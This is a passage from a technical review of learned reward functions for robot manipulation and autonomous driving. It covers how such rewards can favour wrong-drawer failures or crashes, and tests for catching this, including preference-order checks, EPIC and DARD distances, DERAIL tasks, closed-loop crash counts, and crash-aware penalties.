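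*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate for one kind of failure. A simulated robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Sometimes it pulled the upper drawer further out and left the middle one shut. Robometer's recommended training procedure ends an episode as a success when the model gives a probability of success above 0.6. The probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer and in 73% of the real successes.

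Raising the threshold can help in other cases. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model that accepted too many failures when it answered only yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives among 40 attempts that people had labelled. In the drawer task, a higher threshold might remove more successes than failures, because failures were already more likely than successes to pass.

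Robometer did better on failures that visibly undid progress. When a robot dropped a marker on its way to a pen holder, for example, Robometer's score fell sharply while RoboReward's stayed high. Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 100 attempts by a Franka arm, 70 of them failures. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the rest the robot stalled or stopped too soon. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances failures caught against false alarms, Robometer averaged 0.81 and the smaller RoboReward model 0.74.

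### When better rewards train better robots

More accurate rewards have usually produced better policies. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the policy's success. They then trained a real arm on two tasks, testing each policy 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
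| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With ReWiND's reward model, an hour of training raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. Another reward model, which had been worse at ranking failed attempts, raised it only from 8% to 10%.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a real robot arm that started with a 20% success rate. On a single-stage task, Robometer raised the rate to 85% and RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

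Luo and colleagues found that Robometer can reinforce the same kind of mistake even while the success rate rises. They started with a policy that opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened only the wrong drawer in 14.1%, then trained it with different rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 starting situations.

| Reward | Opened the correct drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
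| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

They then ran policies from the simulator on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts per condition. Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the rate of opening only the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. With the simulator's completion signal, the success rate was 20.0% and the wrong-drawer rate was 10.0%. Someone who tracked only successes would have thought both rewards were working.

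Robometer's overall accuracy did little to reveal this problem either. In the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most failures were easy to score correctly because the robot achieved very little.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by modelling training as a process that rewards the policy but penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

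Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, the shares would change as follows:

| Outcome | Starting share | Multiplier | Share after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct drawer | 17.2% | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Only the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 3.39 | 23.0% |
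| Other failures | 68.7% | 1.43 | 47.3% |

The wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score no higher than the successes, as long as they score well above the other failures, which they partly replace.

This explanation also led to correct predictions. In a task where the robot had to stack a red cube, the starting policy chose between two cubes by their position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. Luo and colleagues predicted that training with Robometer would increase the error in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

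They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original place, renders the images again and rescores them with Robometer. In the drawer task, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and training on the new scores no longer increased these failures more than training on the simulator's completion signal did.

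### What carries over to driving

A progress model for driving would have the same weakness before a crash. If its training videos showed only completed journeys, a car one second from hitting a stopped lorry could score about as high as recorded cars at the same point on the route. A high correlation between its scores and the order of frames in safe journeys would not rule this out, so a test would need to include crashes.

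The explanation from the drawer experiment could also apply to driving. Early in training, a driving policy might usually wander off the road but sometimes drive smoothly into the car ahead. If these crashes scored well above the average attempt, training could make them more common, along with good driving. The effect should weaken as the policy improves. Once nearly every journey is safe, the average reward is close to that of good driving, so a crash would have to score almost as high as a safe journey to become more common.

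The false-positive rates don't transfer to driving. Opening the wrong drawer is a failure only because the instruction names an object, and many of the errors in *FailBench* depend on whether a camera can show contact between small parts, whereas a driving simulator can record a collision directly. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer's training doesn't teach it to predict safety-critical states, which a driving reward would need to do before a crash.

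The larger difference is that a robot task has a goal, and the final image often shows whether the robot reached it. Driving is mostly continuous, and a car that has just missed a pedestrian can look exactly like one that was never near anybody, so a score for the final state, like RoboReward's, would miss the danger. A robot that holds a cup above a shelf indefinitely has failed, but a car that waits behind a stopped lorry may be doing the right thing. A reward that pushes a robot to finish could therefore push a car to move when it should wait.

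## Testing a learned reward on crashes and near misses

A driving simulator can produce a crash, return the car to its position a few seconds earlier, and rerun the scene with the brakes on, so researchers can test a learned reward before they train any policy on it. The simplest tests need only recorded paths and some arithmetic, while the most demanding need a full training run. The simple tests are still worth doing because they can find errors that go unnoticed in a full training run.

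### Scoring the seconds before impact

The simplest test needs a set of crashes, the reward function, and the discount factor, time limit and end-of-episode rule that the system will use. The researcher lines up the crashes so that impact is at time zero. For each step in the seconds before impact, they compute the reward and the remaining return (the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode). They then restart the simulator from the same step, let a simple controller brake or swerve, and compute the return of the safe path.

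Take the earlier example of a car travelling towards a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, where braking works from a gap of 40 metres but not from 20. Each step lasts a second, there is no discounting, and the episode ends on impact or ten steps after the gap was 80 metres. A learned reward gives −0.6 for each of the three steps it takes to brake and 0.6 for each step standing still afterwards. These numbers are invented, as are the rewards for holding speed:

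| Seconds before impact | Gap | Reward for holding speed | Remaining return if the car crashes | Return if it brakes now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 80 m | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 60 m | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 40 m | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 20 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | cannot stop |

The reward for holding speed is positive until the crash and peaks two seconds before it, which isn't an error in itself. The remaining return falls as the car approaches the lorry, but this is very little reassurance, because it falls along any path with positive rewards as fewer of them are left to collect.

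The important comparison is between the last two columns. Braking has the higher return at four and three seconds. At two seconds, the last step from which the car can still stop, crashing returns 1.5 and braking returns 1.2, so the reward fails under the criterion for an error. Someone who compared crashing with braking only at the start would have passed the reward, because crashing returns 1.8 there and braking returns 2.4.

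With many crashes, it is better to count the cases where the learned reward favours crashing than to average the margins. Suppose that at the last step where the crash can be avoided, braking returns 2 more than crashing in 95 cases and 3 less in the other five. The average margin is 1.75 in favour of braking, so a plot of average returns would hide the five failures.

For near misses, the recording instead supplies the safe path, because the driver braked in time, and the simulator produces the crash by holding the car's speed constant. This means a person actually drove the safe path, rather than a controller generating it. Scoring each step also avoids the problem in the RELACS comparison, which mixed the approach with the impact by averaging over whole clips.

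In adversarial methods, the discriminator has already trained on the learner's own crashes, labelled 0, so a low score for those crashes may only show that it has memorised them. A fairer test would score crashes from a policy that was not used in training.

This test can only find errors on the paths it scores, and a policy trained to maximise the reward may find others. If the controller fails to find a way out that exists, the researcher will also wrongly record the crash as unavoidable. Like the criterion, the test doesn't measure how much risk of a crash is acceptable under the reward.

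### How many crashes would the reward accept?

Knox and colleagues designed eight sanity checks for driving rewards, two of which directly concern crashes. In the first, the preference-order check, the researcher picks two journeys that almost everyone would rank the same way and checks that their returns give the same ranking. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine published rewards they could test gave the crash the higher return.

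The reward published with the CARLA simulator shows how this happens. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It takes away at most 0.00002 for collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane completely. For a one-kilometre route driven at 60 kilometres per hour, Knox and colleagues calculated the following returns:

- crashing halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
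- staying parked: 0
- completing the route: 1,003

The collision itself costs almost nothing. Most of what the car loses is the reward for the second half of the route.

The two rewards that passed this check could still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with a gamble that ends in a completed journey with probability p and a crash otherwise. They solve for the p at which the two have the same expected return:

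return(parked) = p × return(completed) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

This is the indifference point. If the car completes its journeys more often than this, driving has the higher expected return.

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing takes four seconds, so a successful one returns 0.8 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. The indifference point is a success probability of p = 0.835, so driving has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one attempt in six.

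They convert this into a distance using

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length,

where the 0.5 accounts for the half-finished journey that ends in the crash. For a crossing of about 20 metres, the answer is 0.11 kilometres. The other reward was stricter. Its collision penalty starts at 500 and grows with the square of the car's speed, but its indifference point was still only 1.02 kilometres per collision.

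For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives between collisions. That distance was about 2,000 times what the stricter reward required. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the stricter one did, although one was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say no one should judge by real-world standards.

It takes a surprisingly large penalty to fix this. Rearranging the first formula gives

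p / (1 − p) = (return(parked) − return(crash)) / (return(completed) − return(parked)).

In the intersection example, the denominator is 1.8. If each crossing is 20 metres long, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000, instead of 10, to require about 2,000 kilometres per collision.

The time limit matters too. The same project allowed 60 seconds when parked cars or buildings could block the view. Waiting would then return −3, and if a crossing still took four seconds, the indifference point would fall to 0.65. The car would accept a crash in about one attempt in three, only because waiting carried a larger penalty.

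A huge penalty could teach a beginner policy never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it should be fixed in the training procedure. Training could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the policy improves.

Knox and colleagues tested only hand-written rewards, but they argue that nearly all their checks could also partly evaluate a learned reward, because the checks don't depend on where the reward came from. They say that blindly trusting the results of reward learning is particularly unacceptable in safety-critical applications.

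An invented example shows what the checks could reveal about an adversarial reward. Suppose an episode lasts up to 50 steps, realistic driving scores 0 a step, and sitting parked on an open road scores −2 because hardly any recorded driver does it. The discriminator notices nothing unusual before a crash halfway through. Without discounting, the returns are:

| | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed |
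| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminator's reward alone | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| With 5 added to every step | 150 | 125 | 250 |

The first reward fails the preference-order check. Adding 5 to every step, as Konstantinidis and colleagues did, makes it pass. But the indifference point is then only 0.2, so driving has the higher expected return even if nearly four journeys in five end in a crash. For a constant c large enough to pass the check, the indifference point in this example is 1 − 4/c. With a constant of 33, driving would have the higher expected return as long as fewer than about one journey in eight ended in a crash. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take a constant of 400,000.

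A real discriminator would probably score the last steps before impact lower, which would help. But the example shows why losing future rewards is a weak substitute for a collision penalty when the car has to weigh risks. The check is also difficult to apply to a learned reward, because the −2 is itself an extrapolation if the recordings contain no cars parked on an open road.

These calculations also need details that researchers often leave out. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

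### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Scoring chosen journeys tests a reward only on those journeys. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) propose comparing two whole reward functions over a large sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The result, which they call the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, can be computed without training a policy.

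The calculation has two stages. The first removes any potential-based shaping, so that harmless differences don't count. For a transition from s to s′, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has lowered the rewards for leaving s, it has also lowered the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting that average cancels the effect. The term for s′ does the same at the other end of the transition. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across the sample and turns it into a distance:

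distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

A distance of 0 means that the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 means that they are exact opposites.

The method needs a second reward to compare with, and no one has the true reward for driving. An engineer could use a hand-written reference reward instead. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, since a larger group is more likely to be correct. This is less convincing for crashes, because rewards learned only from crash-free recordings could all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

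Even with a perfect reference, the EPIC distance can be small when the learned reward is wrong near crashes. Suppose the two adjusted rewards are identical in ordinary driving, where they average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In one transition out of 10,000, the car is about to hit something it could still avoid, and the correct value for holding speed is −5 while the learned value is +2. The EPIC distance is then only 0.035. A learned reward whose only error was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 would have the same distance and would probably be harmless.

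The solution is to change which transitions are sampled. If half came from the moments before a collision, and the adjusted rewards stayed the same, the distance would rise to 0.90. A researcher interested in crashes should therefore report a separate distance for the states that precede them.

Gleave and colleagues' own guarantee shows why the sample matters. They prove that if one reward is the true one, the return lost by optimising the other is at most

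16K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times a transition's share of the sample is never below the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If a policy has a 1% chance of making a near-crash transition at some moment, and such transitions make up 0.01% of the sample, K must be at least 100. The guarantee disappears if the sample contains none of them. It also works in only one direction, so a large distance doesn't prove that the learned reward would cause bad driving.

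EPIC can also be misleading when a crash ends the episode, because it ignores a constant added to every reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) likewise lists such shifts among the changes that preserve the best policy. They do preserve it in the endless tasks that Gleave and colleagues assume, but adding 5 to the reward at every step kept the cars of Konstantinidis and colleagues on the track. If the sample contains only steps from before the ending, the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without the constant is exactly zero. To detect the difference, the sample has to include the absorbing state, which doesn't receive the 5, and the steps that lead into it.

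Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC draws the random states independently, so its averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. In driving, such a transition might start 10 metres behind a lorry and end on an empty road in another town. Training doesn't cover anything similar, so a learned reward's values for these transitions are arbitrary and can distort the comparison.

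Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. In simulations of a robot arm and of several agents navigating around each other, DARD was better than the earlier measures at predicting how well trained policies would perform when the rewards were learned.

DARD seems the better choice near a crash. It adjusts the reward for holding speed using the rewards for other actions available at about the same place, including braking. It still uses some extrapolated rewards, because a collision is physically possible even if the demonstrations contain none. A test should include these rewards, since a policy that drives towards the lorry will receive them. DARD also needs an environment model that correctly predicts whether braking would prevent the collision.

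### Small tasks with known answers

Sometimes the fault is in the learning software, not in any particular reward. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of very small tasks for finding such faults, much like unit tests in programming. Each task isolates one possible problem and has a known best answer.

Two of the tasks test for the biases that arise when an episode can end early. Both have the same three states and last at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states until time runs out, or go to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the best policy keeps going. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. The agent isn't given these rewards and has to learn from an expert's demonstrations.

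Freire and colleagues trained three published implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. The direction of the bias therefore depended on the implementation, even though all three were supposed to be the same algorithm.

Either task alone would have been misleading. An implementation with survival bias gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ even if it has learned nothing from the expert. Many driving tests resemble EarlyTerm+, because a crash ends the episode and a longer episode usually means better driving. A driving version of the pair would add a task where the car should finish quickly, such as leaving at the next exit. A system that avoided crashes only to prolong the episode would keep missing the exit.

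The results for a method that learns from pairwise comparisons of behaviours show why it is important to repeat each test. On the EarlyTerm tasks, some runs matched the expert while others did no better than random. The software compared segments of equal length, which all had the same total reward, so it learned nothing and kept its random initial reward. These tasks are simple enough that a random reward sometimes works well.

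Another task, InitShift, is closer to the problem of precursor states. The agent goes left or right at each of two forks. The expert starts at the first fork and goes right twice to collect a reward of 2. The learner starts further along, on the left branch, which the expert never visits. Going left from there gives +1 and going right gives −1.

Every method that learned from the demonstrations failed this task. Those that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because the expert had only moved right, so the learned reward favoured moving right everywhere. A driving reward that favoured holding speed everywhere, the shortcut described earlier, would fail in the same way.

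RiskyPath tests how a method handles chance. A safe route reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches the same goal in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The original maximum-entropy IRL method did badly. It assumes that the expert can choose the whole trajectory, including whether the shortcut succeeds. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, treats the outcome as uncertain and did well. Path scoring and the preference-order check would both miss this problem because they compare outcomes that are already known.

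These tasks are most useful for ruling out software faults before a long training run. Passing all of them doesn't show that a reward learned from real traffic is sound, because the tasks have only a handful of states, and a driving network might still lack the closing speed as an input or rely on an irrelevant cue.

### Using a learned reward to look for failures

The tests so far look for errors in a reward, but a learned reward can also help find errors in a policy. *ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) records a finished driving system in the CARLA simulator on a straight road, at a pedestrian crossing and at a three-way intersection. It then trains AIRL on these recordings, treating the system under test as the expert. The learned reward is high where the car behaves as usual and low where it doesn't.

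The threshold for each scenario is two standard deviations below the average reward. Whenever the reward falls below it during testing, the software adds a little random noise to the camera image or to the actions of the pedestrians and other cars. This is meant to disturb the car only where its driving already seems uncertain.

The largest increases in the failure rates were:

| Type of failure | Increase |
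| --- | --- |
| Collision with a vehicle | 35% |
| Collision with a road object | 23% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 48% |
| Driving off the road | 50% |

These are percentage points. The rate of pedestrian collisions, for example, rose from 0.8% to 48.8%. On the straight road, where the car was alone, it had no collisions even with the noise.

Choosing when to add noise seems to have mattered. In the pedestrian scenario, adding noise to the pedestrians' movements at random times gave a collision rate of 13%, and adding it at every step gave 20%. The second result is surprising because constant noise also covers the moments that ReMAV selects. Perhaps constant noise changes the car's path so much that it no longer reaches those moments in the same way.

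The method depends on dangerous states having a low reward. It would therefore miss a dangerous state with a high reward, such as a car rolling smoothly towards a stopped lorry. If the car under test habitually tailgated, the learned reward for tailgating would not be low, so the software would add no noise when the car tailgated.

To search for rewards that favour crashes, a tester could collect states where the learned reward is high and the time to collision is short. The tester could then use the simulator to check whether braking would still prevent the collision and whether it has a higher return than not braking.

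### Training a policy and counting crashes

The most demanding test is to train a policy on the learned reward and let it drive in a simulator. In this closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next, so it can reach states that no one thought to score. The simulator counts collisions without using the learned reward.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, the 2025 study in which cars could drive on after a collision, shows the scale now possible. The researchers used GPUDrive, a simulator that can run more than a million steps per second, and tested their policies on 10,000 scenarios held out from training. The cars reached their goals 99.8% of the time, and the combined rate of collisions and off-road driving was below 0.8%.

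The scenarios were new to the policy, but the hand-written reward used in training already penalised collisions. The collision count therefore shows that training achieved what the reward was written to encourage. If the reward came only from demonstrations, the same count would be an independent check on it.

*Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2025) used 16 hours of recorded driving around motorway entrances and exits, and found that adding a reinforcement signal improved measures such as the collision rate. This may well be a good way to train, but once collisions enter the training signal, a lower collision rate is no longer independent evidence that the reward learned from the demonstrations is better.

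A policy can have a low collision rate even if its learned reward is flawed. In the worked example with the lorry, a policy that always starts 80 metres away gets its highest return by braking at once, so it never crashes. But the reward is still wrong at 40 metres. If another car swerved away and revealed the lorry at that distance, further training from there would teach the policy to hold its speed.

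Gleave and colleagues warn more generally that a reward ranking only the best outcome correctly can produce perfect behaviour until that outcome becomes unavailable. A closed-loop test should therefore also start some episodes at the last moment when a crash can be avoided, instead of waiting for the policy to reach that point.

Survival bias can also keep the collision rate low, as can stopping training before the policy has discovered a crash with a high return. In the second case, more training would raise both the learned return and the collision rate. It is worth plotting the two together during training, because a collision rate measured only at the end would depend on when the researcher stopped.

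The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If a policy drives 10,000 independent scenarios without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate applies only to scenarios like the ones in the test.

A high collision rate is just as hard to interpret, because either the reward or the training may be at fault. Wulfe and colleagues warn that testing a reward through a trained policy can't separate these two causes. To tell them apart, the researcher can go back to the last moment before each crash when the car could have stopped, and compare the returns for crashing and braking under the learned reward. If braking has the higher return, the policy failed to learn what the reward favoured, and better training may help. If crashing does, better training will only make crashes more frequent.

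## Adding crashes, interventions and penalties to the training signal

When a learned reward favours a crash, more crash-free recordings may not help, because they show that drivers avoid crashes but not how bad a crash is. Researchers have taken the missing information from recordings of crashes, from people who take the wheel when a car is getting into trouble, and from hand-written penalties. The system can also learn something wrong from each of these sources.

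### Learning from crashes

The most direct remedy is to give the system examples of bad driving. In 2020, Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL*, added a second term to GAIL's reward:

reward = −ln(1 − D) + ηC.

C compares the car's current state with two sets of recorded states, one from an expert and one from drives in which the car crashed or skidded. It lies between 0 and 1, and η sets how much it counts. For one setting of its shape parameter, the formula is

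C = (1 + d_crash) / (2 + d_expert + d_crash),

where d_expert and d_crash are the distances from the current state to the two sets. A state at a distance of 1 from the expert set and 3 from the crash set gets 0.67. If the distances are the other way round, it gets 0.33.

This helps most where the discriminator has no data. Lee and colleagues describe a car that reaches a corner for the first time and doesn't slow down. The discriminator has no examples of the learner in that corner, so its score may be too high. But C is low there, because the bad drives include high-speed crashes in corners.

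In TORCS, a racing simulator, MixGAIL reached 95% of the expert's performance after about 2.7 million steps, while GAIL needed 3.7 million. Both learned from about 49,000 state-action pairs, but half of MixGAIL's came from bad driving. On a radio-controlled car that had to steer between temporary walls, GAIL finished at 80% of the expert's performance and MixGAIL at 97%. Neither task involved other traffic, and the published figures measure learning speed and performance, not collision rates.

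Crash recordings also contain ordinary driving, so the same state and action can appear in both the crash data and the demonstrations. When the researchers trained the discriminator directly on the crash data, these shared examples pushed it in opposite directions. That version learned almost as quickly but finished below GAIL. MixGAIL avoids the conflict by using the crash data only in C, not in the discriminator.

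One weakness of C is that it is positive even during a crash, so a dangerous state earns a smaller bonus instead of a penalty. Another is that its distances are averages over every state in a set, so a car that exactly repeats one unusual crash could still be closer to the expert set. The researchers also reduced η during training because a constant η slowed learning later on, so the final reward contains less information about crashes than the early one did.

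### How far back should the blame go?

Suppose a car starts 100 metres from a stationary lorry, drives towards it at 20 metres per second and hits it after ten half-second steps. The car needs 25 metres to stop. Step 8 begins 30 metres from the lorry, so it is the last step at which full braking would prevent the crash. Which of the ten steps should the training data mark as bad?

One option is to mark every step of a crash −1 and every step of a safe journey +1, then train a network to predict the marks. If the network minimises squared error, it learns the average mark for situations that occur in both. The first few steps, with the lorry still far away, also occur in safe journeys. With equal numbers of crashes and safe journeys, these steps get 0. With nine crashes for each safe journey, which is plausible early in training, they get −0.8. Ordinary driving on an open road then has a negative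 reward, so the car can reduce its total penalty by crashing sooner.

Marking only the last step avoids this, but the steps just before it keep their original rewards. If steps 8 and 9 each earn +1 and the final step earns −1, the crash path returns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 from step 8. Braking would return less than crashing if its rewards totalled less than 1.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, propose a compromise in which the marks grow towards the end of the episode. Step t of a successful episode gets +w(t) and step t of a failed one gets −w(t). For an episode of T steps,

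w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, where f(t) = (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1).

The formula comes from a model of what they call trap states. Once a system enters a trap state, every action leads to another one, as when a robot has pushed an object off the table and can't get it back. In the model, f(t) is the chance of falling into a trap at step t, and w(t) approximates the probability that the system is already trapped, given that the episode failed. The parameter α controls how sharply the marks rise. With α = 1, the crash into the lorry would get these marks:

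| Step | Gap at start of step | Every step marked | Last step marked | Time-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 m | −1 | none | 0.00 |
| 5 | 60 m | −1 | none | −0.03 |
| 7 | 40 m | −1 | none | −0.30 |
| 8 | 30 m | −1 | none | −0.69 |
| 9 | 20 m | −1 | none | −0.98 |
| 10 | 10 m | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |

Time weighting works well here because it hardly affects the early steps and gives a substantial negative mark to the last step at which the car could have stopped. But the result depends on α and the length of a step. If the same five seconds contained 50 steps and α stayed at 1, the mark for the last avoidable step would shrink from −0.69 to about −0.0002. An engineer would need to know roughly how long before impact a crash becomes unavoidable, and this varies with speed, road surface and traffic.

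The marks for successful episodes also grow towards the end. Braking hard for a lorry halfway through a long, safe journey therefore gets almost no credit, while whatever the car does on arrival gets nearly the full +1.

Li and colleagues start with successful demonstrations and collect failures from the learner's own attempts. They retrain the reward on both, retrain the policy, and repeat. They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, none of which was driving. In a maze with traps, it averaged a return of 253, compared with 159 for GAIL, 160 for AIRL and 196 for an earlier method that also used failures. When a robot arm had to push an object to a target, its average return was −35, compared with −76 for the next best method. On a simpler reaching task, maximum-entropy IRL did equally well.

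Plots of the learned rewards across the maze show that GAIL, AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL all failed to identify the traps and gave high rewards only to places that the successful demonstrations had visited. The time-weighted reward did identify the traps. This is fairly direct evidence that failed attempts can provide information missing from successful demonstrations.

The weighting also mattered, since replacing it with constant marks of +1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered the final returns in both trap mazes. But the bad steps may be easier to identify in a maze than on a road. A trapped agent can stay trapped until time runs out, so many of its last steps are bad, whereas a car's crash may become unavoidable only a step or two before it happens.

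Driving also lacks a clear division between success and failure. For such tasks, Li and colleagues classify episodes by whether their total return exceeds a threshold. Calculating that return requires a reward function that someone has already written, even though the method is supposed to learn one.

### When a person takes over

A human supervisor can mark the start of the danger by taking the wheel. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use this signal in Expert Intervention Learning, the method they introduce in *Learning from Interventions*. The learner drives while a person watches. If the car begins to skid off the track, the person takes control, brings it back and lets the learner continue.

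While the person lets the learner drive, the method treats the learner's states and actions as good enough. It treats a takeover as a sign that the current state is bad, and the person's driving during the recovery as a nearly optimal way out. It turns each of these assumptions into a constraint on the learner's estimate of long-run value, then updates the estimate to satisfy as many of the accumulated constraints as it can.

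These constraints apply to value, not to the reward for a single step, so no one has to decide how much each earlier step contributed to a crash. A precursor state gets a low value because the person would not let the car continue from there.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated and a real driving task. It learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving, not counting the time the expert spent watching. It also needed less explicit input from the expert than the methods they compared it with. They argue that DAgger requires the expert to label states that a good driver would never enter. The expert also has no control over the car while labelling, which leads to late responses and overcorrection.

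Takeovers can be late as well. Suppose a supervisor notices the lorry when it is 40 metres away but needs a second to react. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, they take over at 20 metres, too late to stop. The software would record the state at 30 metres, the last chance to brake, as good enough. If a nervous supervisor took over at 80 metres, the software would make the opposite error and record ordinary driving as bad. If the supervisor looked away, it would record any dangerous states they missed as good enough.

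A good supervisor prevents most crashes, so the data still contain few of them. A takeover shows that a state is unacceptable, but it doesn't show how much worse a crash would be than a delay.

### Writing the penalty by hand

An engineer can supply that comparison by adding a collision penalty to the learned reward. The size of the penalty needed depends on the other rewards. In the earlier example with a constant of 5, holding speed for ten steps and crashing returned 40.1, while braking returned 36.9. A penalty of about 5.1 on the last step before the crash would make braking the better choice. But if the discriminator lowered its score for braking from −3 a step to −4, the penalty would have to exceed 34. Because the discriminator changes throughout training, a penalty that is large enough in one round may be too small in the next.

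Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, chose the size by trial and error. Their method, called Reward Augmented Imitation Learning or RAIL, combines an adversarial reward with these penalties:

- R for a collision
- R for driving more than 10 centimetres off the road
- R/2 for braking at 3 metres per second squared or harder

If more than one penalty applied, only the largest counted. After trying values between 0 and 5,000, they set R to 2,000. In a second version, with R at 1,000, the off-road penalty rose gradually over the last half metre before the road's edge, and the braking penalty did so as braking increased from 2 to 3 metres per second squared. The collision penalty still applied only on contact.

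The policies learned from recordings of a Californian motorway and controlled 100 cars at a time. Both versions with penalties had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than the same method without them. The penalties also made the driving more realistic. The cars stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds, and their lane changes and the time gaps between them became more like those of human drivers, although no penalty covered either.

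The braking penalty could still cause trouble in an emergency. Stopping from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 of the simulator's steps. With R at 2,000, the braking penalties total 25,000 before discounting. A collision that ends the episode at once incurs a penalty of 2,000, so the written penalties alone would favour hitting the lorry. Emergency stops are rare in ordinary motorway traffic, so the overall collision rate could fall despite this flaw.

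### Waymo's distance-based penalty

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did without a learned reward. Their method, BC-SAC, comes from the self-driving company Waymo and its collaborators. It trains a policy to maximise

return from a written reward + λ × log-probability of the recorded drivers' actions.

The second part is a form of behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. Since cloning teaches the car normal driving, the written reward only has to cover safety. Its collision term is

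min(d − 1, 0),

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. The term is 0 beyond one metre, −0.5 at half a metre and −1 on contact. A similar term for the edge of the road falls from 0 at one metre inside to −2 at one metre outside.

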